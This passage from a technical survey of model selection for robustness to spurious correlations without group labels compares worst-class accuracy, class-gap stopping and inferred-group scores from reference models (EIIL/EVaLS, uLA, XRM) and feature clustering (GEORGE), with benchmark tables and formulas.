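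| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| NICO++ | 3 | 0.20 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| ImageNetBG | 0 | none annotated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Living17 | 0 | none annotated | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Gains from using balanced accuracy are mostly larger on datasets with strong class imbalance. Five of these six datasets gain between 6 and 31 points, and none of the other six gains more than 4.2. When classes are equal in size, balanced accuracy equals overall accuracy, so the two have identical regrets on MultiNLI, ImageNetBG and Living17. But the balanced datasets also had less room to improve, since stopping on overall accuracy never lost more than 7.1 points there. ImageNetBG and Living17 provide no evidence about hidden groups, because without annotated attributes their "groups" are just the classes.

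Worst-class accuracy had its lowest regrets on MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict deaths from clinical notes, and CheXpert, where the task is to identify chest X-rays with no illness. In both datasets, the attribute is almost unrelated to the class. Classifiers do poorly on the worst groups mainly because those groups belong to a rare class, and worst-class accuracy measures this kind of failure. These results are good evidence for the score as a remedy for class imbalance, but they hardly test it against a spurious attribute.

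Waterbirds has the strongest spurious correlation of the twelve, but its regret is only 0.8 because its evenly split validation set makes selection easy. Each minority group makes up half of its class in that set, so a class score rises by half a point for every point the group gains. Even simpler scores do well on this set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, a method that reweights training data using a reference set. POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9 per cent with validation group labels and 89.3 per cent without them, using mean validation accuracy for selection. The reference set also changed, so the 1.6-point difference can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. The paper links the result to a validation set that is representative of the test set.

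CXRMultisite is the exception among the imbalanced datasets. The task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital collections. The dataset was built so that 90 per cent of the pneumonia patients come from one collection and 90 per cent of the healthy patients from the other. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would therefore get 90 per cent of each class right. Its worst-class and balanced accuracy would both be 90 per cent and its class gap would be zero, but it would misclassify everyone in the two minority groups.

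Several trained models score much like the hospital-only classifier. Yang and colleagues trained GroupDRO without group labels, using the classes as its groups. It reached 90.4 per cent balanced accuracy, 0.0 per cent worst-group accuracy and a mean of 50.2 per cent over the four groups, where the hospital-only classifier would score 90, 0 and 50. ReWeightCRT, which retrains the last layer with more weight on the rare class, reached 90.4 per cent balanced accuracy and 1.4 per cent on the worst group. With group labels in training, ReWeightCRT reached 27.8 per cent on the worst group, but its balanced accuracy fell to 66.8 per cent. Selecting by balanced accuracy would therefore favour the less robust version by more than 23 points.

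The regret of 6.9 on this dataset is probably as low as it is because the runs contained few robust models to miss. Even when Yang and colleagues selected with validation group labels, no method trained without group labels exceeded 5.4 per cent on the worst group. (Their summary table lists 48 to 57 per cent for the same methods. At least for ERM this cannot be worst-group accuracy, since its balanced accuracy of 50 per cent and overall accuracy of 98.3 show that it labelled essentially everyone healthy.)

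### Choosing hyperparameters as well

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues also tested full model selection. They tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations per method and chose among them once by worst-group and once by worst-class validation accuracy. They report an average drop of under 2 points across the benchmark with worst-class selection, but on CelebA the 17 methods that could run without training group labels lost 5.7 points on average. ERM lost nothing there, while eight methods lost more than 5 points. The average loss was 4.8 points on CivilComments and only 0.1 on Waterbirds.

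Balanced Softmax on CelebA shows how the loss occurs. The first three columns below come from the benchmark. The last two are calculated from them, using the fact that 2,660 of the 19,962 test faces are blond.

| Selection score | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Blond class | Non-blond class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 83.3% | 91.9% | 93.9% | about 96.6% | about 91.2% |
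| Worst-class accuracy | 69.6% | 94.5% | 94.2% | about 93.8% | about 94.6% |

The more robust model labels faces "blond" more readily. This helps blond men but causes errors on non-blond faces, so its worst-class accuracy is its accuracy on the non-blond class, which contains no blond men. Choosing the model with the higher worst-class accuracy therefore gains about 2.6 points on the weakest class but loses 13.7 on the worst group. Correcting class imbalance helps the minority here, but worst-class accuracy peaks when the two classes are about equally accurate, and blond men continue to benefit beyond that point.

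### BAM's stopping rule

Li and colleagues use the class gap in Bias Amplification (BAM), a two-stage method similar to JTT. In the first stage, each training example gets its own trainable correction, which is added to the network's output. The corrections can fit the labels of difficult examples, so the network learns mostly the easy patterns, including the spurious attribute. The second stage drops the corrections, repeats the examples the network got wrong, and continues training the same network. Without group labels, Li and colleagues stop training where the class gap on the validation set is smallest.

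The rule rests on the fact that each class's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its groups. If all group accuracies lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the class accuracies do too. So if two classes differ by 10 points, some pair of groups must differ by at least 10. A small class gap does not guarantee similar group accuracies, as the hospital-only classifier shows.

Li and colleagues tuned BAM and their own runs of JTT under both rules. The table gives worst-group test accuracy over three seeds, with standard deviations.

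| Dataset | BAM, group labels | BAM, class gap | JTT, group labels | JTT, class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2 ± 0.3% | 89.1 ± 0.2% | 86.8 ± 1.6% | 87.1 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 83.5 ± 0.9% | 80.1 ± 3.3% | 78.7 ± 1.2% | 75.4 ± 3.3% |
| MultiNLI | 71.2 ± 1.6% | 70.8 ± 1.5% | 68.1 ± 0.9% | 66.5 ± 0.6% |
| CivilComments | 79.3 ± 2.7% | 79.3 ± 2.7% | 77.7 ± 1.7% | 77.7 ± 1.7% |

The two largest losses, each about 3 points, are on CelebA, where the results also vary more between seeds. For comparison, JTT scored 40.6 per cent on CelebA when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, although they searched different settings. On CivilComments the two rules apparently chose the same models, since even the standard deviations match.

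These results cover a narrow pool of models. Every candidate for BAM came from a grid of 18 or 27 hyperparameter combinations and already gave extra weight to likely minority examples, so the class gap was not tested on a model that had settled on the spurious attribute in both classes. On Waterbirds, the gap fluctuated while the model was learning nothing useful, so Li and colleagues ignored any result where the gap had jumped by more than 10 points since the previous measurement. A model that has learned little can have a small gap because it is equally poor on every class, which may also explain the class gap's regret of 27.2 points on NICO++, a set of 60 object classes.

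Some of their other experiments suggest that the class gap can track robustness during a BAM run even when the classes are balanced. They built a version of Waterbirds with equal classes, with 1,800 images in each majority group and 200 to 800 in each minority group. They also built a dataset that joins images of cars and trucks to images of the digits 0 and 1, again including versions with equal classes. They report that worst-group accuracy rose as the class gap fell in all 48 experiments with equal classes. But they plot only a selection of the training curves, give no regret values, and again include only models trained with BAM.

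### Signs that a class score is uninformative

Near-ties are the easiest warning sign to check. In the class that decides between the two leading candidates, $b$ is the number of examples that only the first gets right, and $c$ is the number that only the second gets right. The first candidate's lead is $b-c$, and chance alone typically shifts it by about $\sqrt{b+c}$. If the lead is less than twice that, the score does not reliably separate the candidates. In the CelebA example above, the lead was six faces and the chance variation was at least 11. Passing this check means only that the class accuracies really differ, and the difference may come entirely from the majority group.

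Balanced classes that every candidate finds easy are another warning. Balanced accuracy then repeats average accuracy, and worst-class accuracy usually adds little. High scores are no reassurance unless they are very high. For a group with share $q$ of its class,

$$A_{\text{minority}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-A_y}{q}.$$

If a group makes up 5 per cent of a class, a classifier can reach 95 per cent accuracy on the class while getting every member of the group wrong, whereas 99 per cent class accuracy guarantees at least 80 per cent on the group. Users without group labels don't know the group's share $q$, but they can try plausible values. A low worst-class accuracy is more conclusive, because worst-group accuracy cannot exceed it. For example, a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy on its weakest class cannot reach 80 per cent on every group.

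It also helps to look at each class's accuracy, not just the minimum. If the weakest class changes from one candidate to the next, the worst-class accuracies come from different classes, and a minority group in the other class may be left out of the comparison, as blond men were with Balanced Softmax. For the class gap, it is worth checking that the accuracies themselves are high and that the gap is not hovering around one value during training, because Li and colleagues found that the gap was related to worst-group accuracy only when it did not hover.

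## Inferring validation groups from a biased model's mistakes

Class accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on a small minority group because the rest of the class outnumbers it. A *reference model*, a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute, can help separate the group from the rest of the class. It tends to misclassify examples where the attribute is misleading, and many of those belong to minority groups. JTT repeats the misclassified examples in its training data. Users can also run a reference model on validation data and use its mistakes to define *inferred groups*, which replace annotated groups in model selection.

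Researchers have proposed several ways to infer validation groups from a biased model's mistakes since 2021, but the approach has not become standard practice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses true worst-group accuracy to select checkpoints for every method it compares, even those that need no group labels in training.

### From mistakes to a selection score

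The user obtains a reference model, sorts the validation examples into cells by class label and the reference model's prediction, and measures each candidate's accuracy in every cell. A candidate's score is either its lowest cell accuracy or the mean of its cell accuracies.

Suppose a validation set of 10,000 images has the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, and the reference model classifies by background alone. Each cell then contains exactly one group. The table shows the scores of models A and B from the earlier example.

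| Label | Reference model's prediction | Images | Group in the cell | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird | landbird | 7,300 | landbirds on land | 99% | 95% |
| waterbird | waterbird | 2,200 | waterbirds on water | 99% | 95% |
| landbird | waterbird | 380 | landbirds on water | 80% | 90% |
| waterbird | landbird | 120 | waterbirds on land | 60% | 88% |
| **Lowest cell** | | | | **60%** | **88%** |
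| **Mean of the cells** | | | | **84.5%** | **92.0%** |
| **Average accuracy** | | | | **97.8%** | **94.7%** |

Both cell scores select B, the robust model, while average accuracy selects A.

Now suppose the reference model classifies every image correctly. The two cells for its mistakes are empty, and each remaining cell is a whole class. The lowest cell accuracy is then worst-class accuracy, and the mean cell accuracy is balanced accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy if the classes are the same size. The reference model therefore adds no information, and the user selects A, which leads on all three scores.

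A useful reference model has to predict the spurious attribute well and the class badly. Ordinary training often makes the model too good at predicting the class. For example, an ERM network that correctly classifies 60 per cent of waterbirds on land would place only 40 per cent of them in the group inferred from its mistakes.

### Majority examples in the minority cell

A reference model can also make mistakes on majority examples, perhaps because a bird is blurred or the model has barely been trained. Let $c$ be the fraction of a minority cell that consists of majority examples. If these are about as easy as the rest of the majority group, a candidate's measured accuracy in the cell is

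$$A_{\text{cell}}=(1-c)\,A_{\text{minority}}+c\,A_{\text{majority}}.$$

On waterbirds, B leads A by 28 points in the minority group and trails by 4 in the majority group. Its measured lead is therefore $28(1-c)-4c=28-32c$ points.

| Majority share of the cell, $c$ | A | B | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 88.0% | 28.0 |
| 0.25 | 69.8% | 89.8% | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 79.5% | 91.5% | 12.0 |
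| 0.75 | 89.3% | 93.3% | 4.0 |
| 0.875 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.95 | 97.1% | 94.7% | −2.4 |

The last row has the same mix of groups as the waterbird class, so it gives the same result as class accuracy. Any reference model that lowers $c$ below 0.95 improves on class labels, but the ranking of A and B is correct only when $c$ is below 0.875.

Adding enough majority images to bring $c$ to one half doubles the size of the cell, but that does not make up for the smaller lead. If A and B make their mistakes independently, detecting a 12-point lead takes nearly four times as many images as detecting a 28-point lead. Minority images that the reference model classifies correctly do less damage. They move to a much larger cell, where they hardly affect the result, and leave the minority cell smaller but no less pure.

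*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives a recent example of a high $c$. It identifies likely minority images in Waterbirds by a network's sensitivity to perturbed inputs, without using a reference model's mistakes. The method flags about twice as many images as there are in the minority groups, so at least half of the flagged images belong to the majority. Rebalancing the training data with them still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent in a single run. Giving extra weight to some majority images does little harm in training, but in a selection score those images dilute the accuracy difference between a robust candidate and a biased one.

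### A reference model stopped after one epoch

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, proposed a procedure that uses no group labels for training or validation. Their poster, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, describes training a network for a single epoch with various hyperparameter settings and keeping the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. The training and validation examples that this network misclassifies form an inferred minority group. They then train candidate models with more weight on the training examples in that group, using either fixed weights or GroupDRO.

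To score the candidates, they use $K$ reference models instead of one. Each reference model $k$ produces its own inferred groups $\hat g_k$, and a candidate's score is its mean worst-group accuracy:

$$S(f)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{WGA}(f;\hat g_k).$$

Average accuracy is useful for choosing the reference model, though not the final model, because it favours models that rely on the spurious attribute. After one epoch, a network has had little time to learn subtler features, so the most accurate setting is likely to be the one in which the network learned the spurious attribute best. High accuracy also keeps $c$ low. If 5 per cent of examples are minority examples, a reference model that misclassifies all of them and nothing else is 95 per cent accurate. If its accuracy is only 90 per cent, it also misclassifies an equal number of majority examples, and $c$ is one half.

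Using several reference models gives more influence to examples that all of them misclassify, because these appear in every inferred minority group. The score then depends less on which majority examples one network happened to get wrong, though the average value of $c$ does not fall. Bardenhagen and colleagues report that larger ensembles made the choice of stopping time for the second stage more reliable. They also found that tuning the first stage with true group labels, as JTT does, can identify more of the minority examples, but the share of flagged examples that belonged to the minority stayed about the same.

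The weak point is the fixed stopping time of one epoch. An epoch is 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA, so with the same batch size the CelebA reference model gets 34 times as many updates. Nothing guarantees that both networks have learned the spurious attribute and little else by then.

### EVaLS: splitting validation data with EIIL

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, a different way to infer groups from a reference model. EIIL builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method for data from several *environments*, such as photographs from different places. IRM looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. To check this, it multiplies the model's outputs by a number $w$ and measures how fast each environment's loss changes with $w$ at $w = 1$. The rate of change is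 zero if the outputs are already scaled correctly for that environment.

EIIL reverses the procedure. It keeps the reference model $\Phi$ fixed and looks for the division of the data that makes this rate of change as large as possible. Each example $i$ has an adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. With $N$ examples, the loss in the environment and the objective are

$$\tilde R^e(w,\mathbf q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \mathbf q^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf q}\left\|\nabla_w\tilde R^e(w,\mathbf q)\right\|_{w=1}.$$

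After the search, each example goes to its more probable environment.

The connection with mistakes is easiest to see with two classes. Let $m_i$ be the reference model's output for the correct class minus its output for the other class, which is negative when the model is wrong. With the usual logistic loss, example $i$ contributes $-m_i/(1+e^{m_i})$ to the rate of change. This is negative for correct predictions and positive for mistakes. The two cancel when they are mixed, so the total is largest when one environment contains all the mistakes and the other contains all the correct predictions. If the reference model uses only the spurious attribute, the first environment contains the examples that break the spurious correlation and the second contains those that follow it. Creager and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

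A real search may stop well short of that division. A confident mistake with $m_i=-6$ contributes about 6, while an equally confident correct prediction contributes only about −0.015. Moving confidently correct examples between groups therefore barely changes the objective, so the search may leave them close to where they started.

Creager and colleagues also tested how much EIIL depends on its reference model. They used coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time on average, and varied the share of wrong labels. When more than 20 per cent of labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did. The ERM reference model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on hand-made environments. When fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a rule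 that used only colour, EIIL worked well at every noise level. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model than with a fully trained one.

They used the inferred environments for training and tuned their hyperparameters with true group labels where they could. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) used the environments for model selection instead. Their method, EVaLS, starts with a trained ERM network and a validation set split randomly in two. They retrain the network's last layer on one part with various settings. On the other part, they run EIIL with the ERM network as the reference model, then split each of the two resulting environments by class into cells. They select the candidate with the highest accuracy on its worst cell, which they call worst environment accuracy.

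To check the cells, Ghaznavi and colleagues measured group shift, the difference between a minority group's share of its class in one environment and its share in the other. It was 16.6 percentage points for one Waterbirds class, 50.5 for the other, and 14.1 for blond faces in CelebA. Since men make up only 6 per cent of the blond validation faces, their share must be at most 6 per cent in one cell and therefore at most about 20 per cent in the other. At least four fifths of the "minority" cell must then be women, so $c$ is at least 0.8.

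Even such a diluted cell can be more useful than class accuracy. In the previous section's comparison, a model that relies on gender had 85 per cent accuracy on blond women and 45 per cent on blond men, while a robust model had 83 and 80 per cent. The robust model leads by only 0.2 points across all blond validation faces, but by 5.4 points in a cell that is one fifth men.

EVaLS reached a worst-group test accuracy of 85.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 47.4 per cent for the ERM network it started from. Part of this gain comes from the candidate pool, which contained only models retrained on data chosen to be more balanced. The worst setting was about 16 points below the best in worst-group validation accuracy on CelebA, which limited how much a bad choice could lose.

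Ghaznavi and colleagues also replaced EIIL with two simpler ways of dividing the selection data. One uses the ERM network's mistakes directly, and the other uses the mistakes of a random, untrained last layer on top of that network's features. The table gives worst-group test accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations.

| How the selection data are divided | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
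|---|---|---|---|
| ERM network's mistakes | 82.1 ± 1.2% | 48.4 ± 11.6% | 79.2 ± 2.9% |
| Random last layer's mistakes | 88.7 ± 1.0% | 78.1 ± 5.1% | 82.4 ± 3.2% |
| EIIL | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |

Dividing CelebA by the ERM network's mistakes led to models that were no more robust than the ERM network, with an average accuracy of only 69.5 per cent. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels and corrupted images. A well-trained network's prediction differs from a wrong label, so mislabelled faces collect in the cell for its mistakes, and a candidate can raise its score there by predicting the wrong labels. This violates the contamination formula's assumption that the majority examples in the cell are ordinary.

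The random layer does surprisingly well because the ERM network's features already separate the groups to some extent, so a random boundary through them often divides the groups unevenly. But the results depend on which layer is drawn, and on CelebA they were lower and more variable than with EIIL.

EVaLS is meant only for spurious correlations. In the toxic class of CivilComments, the group shift was 0.8 points, and in two of the three MultiNLI classes it was 1.1 and 1.9. With shifts this small, the cells are nearly random subsets of each class, and worst-environment accuracy becomes a noisier version of worst-class accuracy. A user without group labels cannot measure the shift, and so cannot tell directly whether this has happened.

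Inferred groups can reflect spurious attributes nobody has noticed, which is a potential advantage over annotations. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this by joining pictures of vehicles or animals to a second image with two spurious attributes, its type (a digit or a piece of clothing) and its colour. They treated type as annotated and colour as unknown. When colour matched the class 95 per cent of the time, selecting with inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2 per cent, compared with 48.5 for selecting with the type labels. Inferred groups also led by about 3 points at two weaker colour correlations, although the standard deviations there were as large as 4.8 points.

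### uLA: a linear probe on self-supervised features

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) restrict the form of the reference model to limit what it can learn. Their method, uLA, first trains a network without class labels, using self-supervised learning. In their main version, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then freeze the network and train a single linear layer on its features to predict the class. This *linear probe* is the reference model. On Waterbirds, they use an existing network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, instead of their own self-supervised one.

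A linear layer has too little capacity to memorise unusual training examples, so it tends to use whatever feature predicts the class most easily. Corrupted CIFAR-10, one of the test datasets, shows this. It has ten classes of small images and ten types of corruption, and in the version used here, 99 per cent of each class's training images have the corruption assigned to that class. A classifier that used only the corruption would score 99 per cent on similar data and 10 per cent on a test set where classes and corruptions are unrelated. A linear classifier on the self-supervised features scored 98.9 and 36.5 per cent respectively.

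uLA sorts validation examples by their label $y$ and by the class $b$ that the probe predicts. With $C$ classes, this gives up to $C^2$ cells $S_{y,b}$. The score for candidate $f$ is its mean accuracy over the cells:

$$\text{BalAcc}(f)=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{b=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

Using the predicted class preserves more information than recording only whether the probe was right. If the probe mistakes a frog for a ship, the image probably has the corruption that usually accompanies ships. With ten classes, however, there are 100 cells, 90 of which contain mistakes. If a class had 1,000 validation images, about ten would have a mismatched corruption, roughly one for each of the nine other types. The lowest of so many accuracies would mostly reflect chance. Tsirigotis and colleagues therefore use the mean on datasets with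 many classes and the lowest cell accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Small cells can mislead model selection even when the group labels are real. In experiments on CelebA, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes the choice of a worse model to very sparse minority groups in the validation data.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score on corrupted CIFAR-10 by running two hyperparameter searches over the same range of settings. One search used the linear probe as its reference model, and the other used a network trained end to end on the class labels. For each training run, they compared the best validation score with the selected checkpoint's average test accuracy, with each group weighted equally.

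| Reference model | Pearson correlation with test accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised network with linear probe | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Fully supervised network | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

Both scores are informative about robustness. The self-supervised reference model did better, but the intervals overlap and the difference is only about two standard errors. Tsirigotis and colleagues also report that its score stayed closely related to test accuracy among the highest-scoring runs, which are the ones that matter for selection.

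They explain the weaker result by saying that a supervised network may fit the training set entirely, which makes the score equal to ordinary accuracy. This is the extreme case from the worked example, but it would require the network to classify the validation images correctly too. An ERM network in their experiments averaged only 25.8 per cent accuracy across the test groups, so it still misclassified most images with a mismatched corruption.

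uLA's search may also contribute, because it varies how long the reference model trains along with the candidate's own settings, so different candidates can be scored on different cells. If a candidate's reference model makes few mistakes on minority examples, its cells resemble whole classes and its score may be high for that reason alone. A supervised reference model would be more prone to this because it can fit more of the data. Users can avoid the problem by fixing one reference model before comparing candidates.

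The experiment covers only one artificial dataset and measures mean accuracy over the groups, not worst-group accuracy. All the candidates were also uLA models. During training, uLA adds $\eta\log\hat p(y\mid b)$ to a candidate's output for class $y$, where $\hat p(y\mid b)$ is estimated from how often class $y$ occurs when the probe predicts $b$. This term accounts for the spurious correlation, so the candidate has less need to learn it. Setting $\eta$ to 0 would give ordinary ERM, but the search range for this dataset started at 1. The correlation between the score and accuracy therefore shows how well the score ranks uLA models, and the result could differ for a user choosing between uLA and other methods.

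### XRM: twin networks that reinforce each other's mistakes

Early stopping and linear probes are both meant to keep the reference model from learning the minority examples. XRM (Pezeshki et al., 2024) changes the labels of those examples instead.

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, called twins. Each twin trains only on its own examples, with equal weight for each class.
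2. At every training step, have each twin classify the examples assigned to the other one, which it has not trained on.
3. Where this held-out prediction differs from the example's current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence.
4. Continue training on the changed labels until the networks converge.

If the twin gives its predicted class a probability $p$ and there are $C$ classes, the probability of changing the label is

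$$P(\text{flip})=\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

With two classes, this is $2p-1$, so a twin changes the label with probability 0.5 when it is 75 per cent confident and 0.9 when it is 95 per cent confident. A prediction at chance level ($p=1/C$) never changes a label, so the nearly random predictions at the start of training have little effect.

Suppose a training image shows a waterbird on land. The twin that has not trained on it predicts "landbird" from the background with 95 per cent confidence, so the label probably changes to "landbird". The other twin then trains on the image with its new label, and an example that contradicted the background rule now supports it. As more labels change, both twins rely on the background more consistently. Pezeshki and colleagues estimate that without these changes, each twin would classify about half of the minority examples correctly,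 which would spread the minority across both inferred environments.

XRM also needs a way to choose the twins' hyperparameters without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues try ten combinations and keep the pair whose final labels differ most often from the originals. On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels was closely related to the worst-group accuracy of the model later trained on the inferred groups, and nearly all the changed labels were in the two minority groups.

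However, the rule itself does not protect against contamination. In the Waterbirds training set, twins that classified every image by its background would change 240 of the 4,795 labels, or 5 per cent. Any further changes would affect majority images and raise $c$, but would still count in the pair's favour. The only safeguard is to discard pairs that misclassify every example of a class.

The chosen twins then divide both the training and the validation data by the *cross-mistake rule*. If $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the two twins' predictions, then

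$$e(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat y_a(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ \hat y_b(x)\neq y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each combination of class and $e$ is one inferred group, so two classes give four groups. Users then select the candidate with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group. The rule must use the original label $y$. The short program printed with the paper overwrites the training labels but not the validation labels, so anyone who reuses it should keep a copy of the original training labels.

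The rule flags an example if either twin misclassifies it, so it finds more minority examples than a single network would, but it can also flag more majority examples. If each twin misclassified a different 2 per cent of the majority, the rule would flag 4 per cent. On Waterbirds the twins' predictions agreed closely, which limits this effect.

Users can also inspect the inferred groups. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, which has no annotated attributes. The aeroplanes that the twins classified correctly were mostly against blue skies and the deer were mostly in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones had less typical backgrounds. A shared background suggests which attribute the reference model used, but someone still has to judge whether that attribute is spurious.

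The twins' settings do not seem to need precise tuning. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues varied the twins' learning rate and weight penalty and trained a GroupDRO model on each resulting set of groups. The pair with the most changed labels led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3 per cent, and pairs with quite different settings did almost as well. GroupDRO's settings stayed the same, so this experiment tests the inferred groups as training data, not as a way to choose between candidate models.

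## Clusters, loss tails and disagreement as selection scores

Every method in the previous section needs a reference model that makes mistakes on the right examples. Users can also look for minority groups in clusters of examples, a candidate's largest losses, or its predictions on unlabelled data.

### Clusters in a network's features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method based on the fact that a network's prediction depends only on its features. If the network is much less accurate on waterbirds on land than on other waterbirds, the two groups must differ in those features, so clustering may separate them.

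1. Train an ERM network and record its last hidden layer's output for every example.
2. Compress these outputs to one or two dimensions.
3. Within each class, fit between 2 and 10 clusters and keep the number with the highest average silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five pieces. Keep a piece as a new cluster if its silhouette score is higher than the same points had before and it is not too small. (GEORGE skips this step for one-dimensional data.)
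5. Assign each validation example to a cluster within its class, and score candidates by their accuracy on the worst cluster.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. If $a_i$ is example $i$'s mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its mean distance to the nearest other cluster, then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

which is near 1 for a tight, isolated cluster and negative for an example that lies closer to another cluster.

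GEORGE also uses the clusters as groups for GroupDRO training. The table compares the resulting models with ERM. The U-MNIST task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five, and 95 per cent of the eights are missing from the training data.

| Dataset | Model | Worst true group | Worst cluster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 63.3% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| | GEORGE | 76.2% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
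| U-MNIST | ERM | 93.9% | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| | GEORGE | 95.7% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| CelebA | ERM | 41.1% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
| | GEORGE | 52.4% | 71.8% | 94.8% |

On all three datasets, choosing by worst-cluster accuracy gives the more robust model, while choosing by average accuracy gives the other. But this is an easy test, because GEORGE trained its model to do well on these same clusters. On Waterbirds, the cluster score overstates GEORGE's worst-group accuracy by 17 points and ERM's by 13.5, so a model trained some other way could be more robust than GEORGE's and still score lower.

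The score is too high because the clusters are impure. In the Waterbirds training set, GEORGE consistently found a cluster that held at least 95 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but those birds could make up as little as 15 per cent of the cluster. In the notation of the previous section, $c$ could be as high as 0.85, which would shrink model B's 28-point lead over model A to less than one point. The figures above weight the rare groups down to their training shares. Without that weighting, the evenly split data make the clusters purer, and Sohoni and colleagues report that worst-cluster accuracy is then within 2 points of worst-group accuracy for both models.

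On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE also depends more on a model's mistakes than its description suggests. The silhouette score favoured clustering on a single dimension, the distance from the ERM network's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to picking out the examples the network got wrong.

Choosing features by silhouette score can also mean discarding the better ones. Well-separated clusters are not necessarily the ones on which candidates differ. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 52.4 to 86.0 per cent, level with GroupDRO trained on the true groups. But the BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores than the ERM clusters on every dataset, so the automatic rule would have rejected them. On the other datasets BiT did worse.

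### How many clusters

A minority group stays mixed with the rest of its class when there are too few clusters, and the lowest cluster accuracy is mostly noise when there are too many, as with uLA's 100 small cells. Suppose a class has 1,000 validation images split into 100 clusters of ten, and a candidate's true accuracy is 90 per cent in every cluster. The chance that at least one cluster shows an accuracy of 60 per cent or lower is about 72 per cent.

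Splitting each class into too many clusters also harms training. On U-MNIST, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 95.0 per cent with 2 clusters per class, 96.3 with 5, 95.9 with 10, 94.4 with 25 and 90.8 with 100.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) test cluster-based selection on tabular data in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables that predicts a new row's label by comparing the row with labelled rows supplied as context. Their method adjusts only 8,320 parameters of one such model, TabPFN-3. It clusters the training rows within each class by their TabPFN features and chooses 2, 4, 6 or 8 clusters by silhouette score. It then assigns each validation row to the nearest cluster centre in its class and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on the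 worst cluster.

On five benchmarks, including predicting income and loan default, this raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 72.6 per cent. The same adaptation with true groups reached 73.7. (For each dataset, Kim and colleagues compute worst-group accuracy separately for attributes such as sex and race, then average the results.)

Selecting the number of clusters by silhouette score gave two per class every time. The next table shows the average worst-group accuracy with other numbers of clusters per class. ACS Income is a set of US census records, and the figures are for models trained and tested within one state.

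| Clusters per class | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 72.6% | 68.4% | 63.9% | 61.4% |
| ACS Income, three states | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% |

Using two clusters gave the best results by 4 points on the benchmarks and the worst by 1 to 2 points on the census data. The silhouette score was therefore a reasonable guide here, but the number of clusters affected both training and selection, and the table does not separate these effects.

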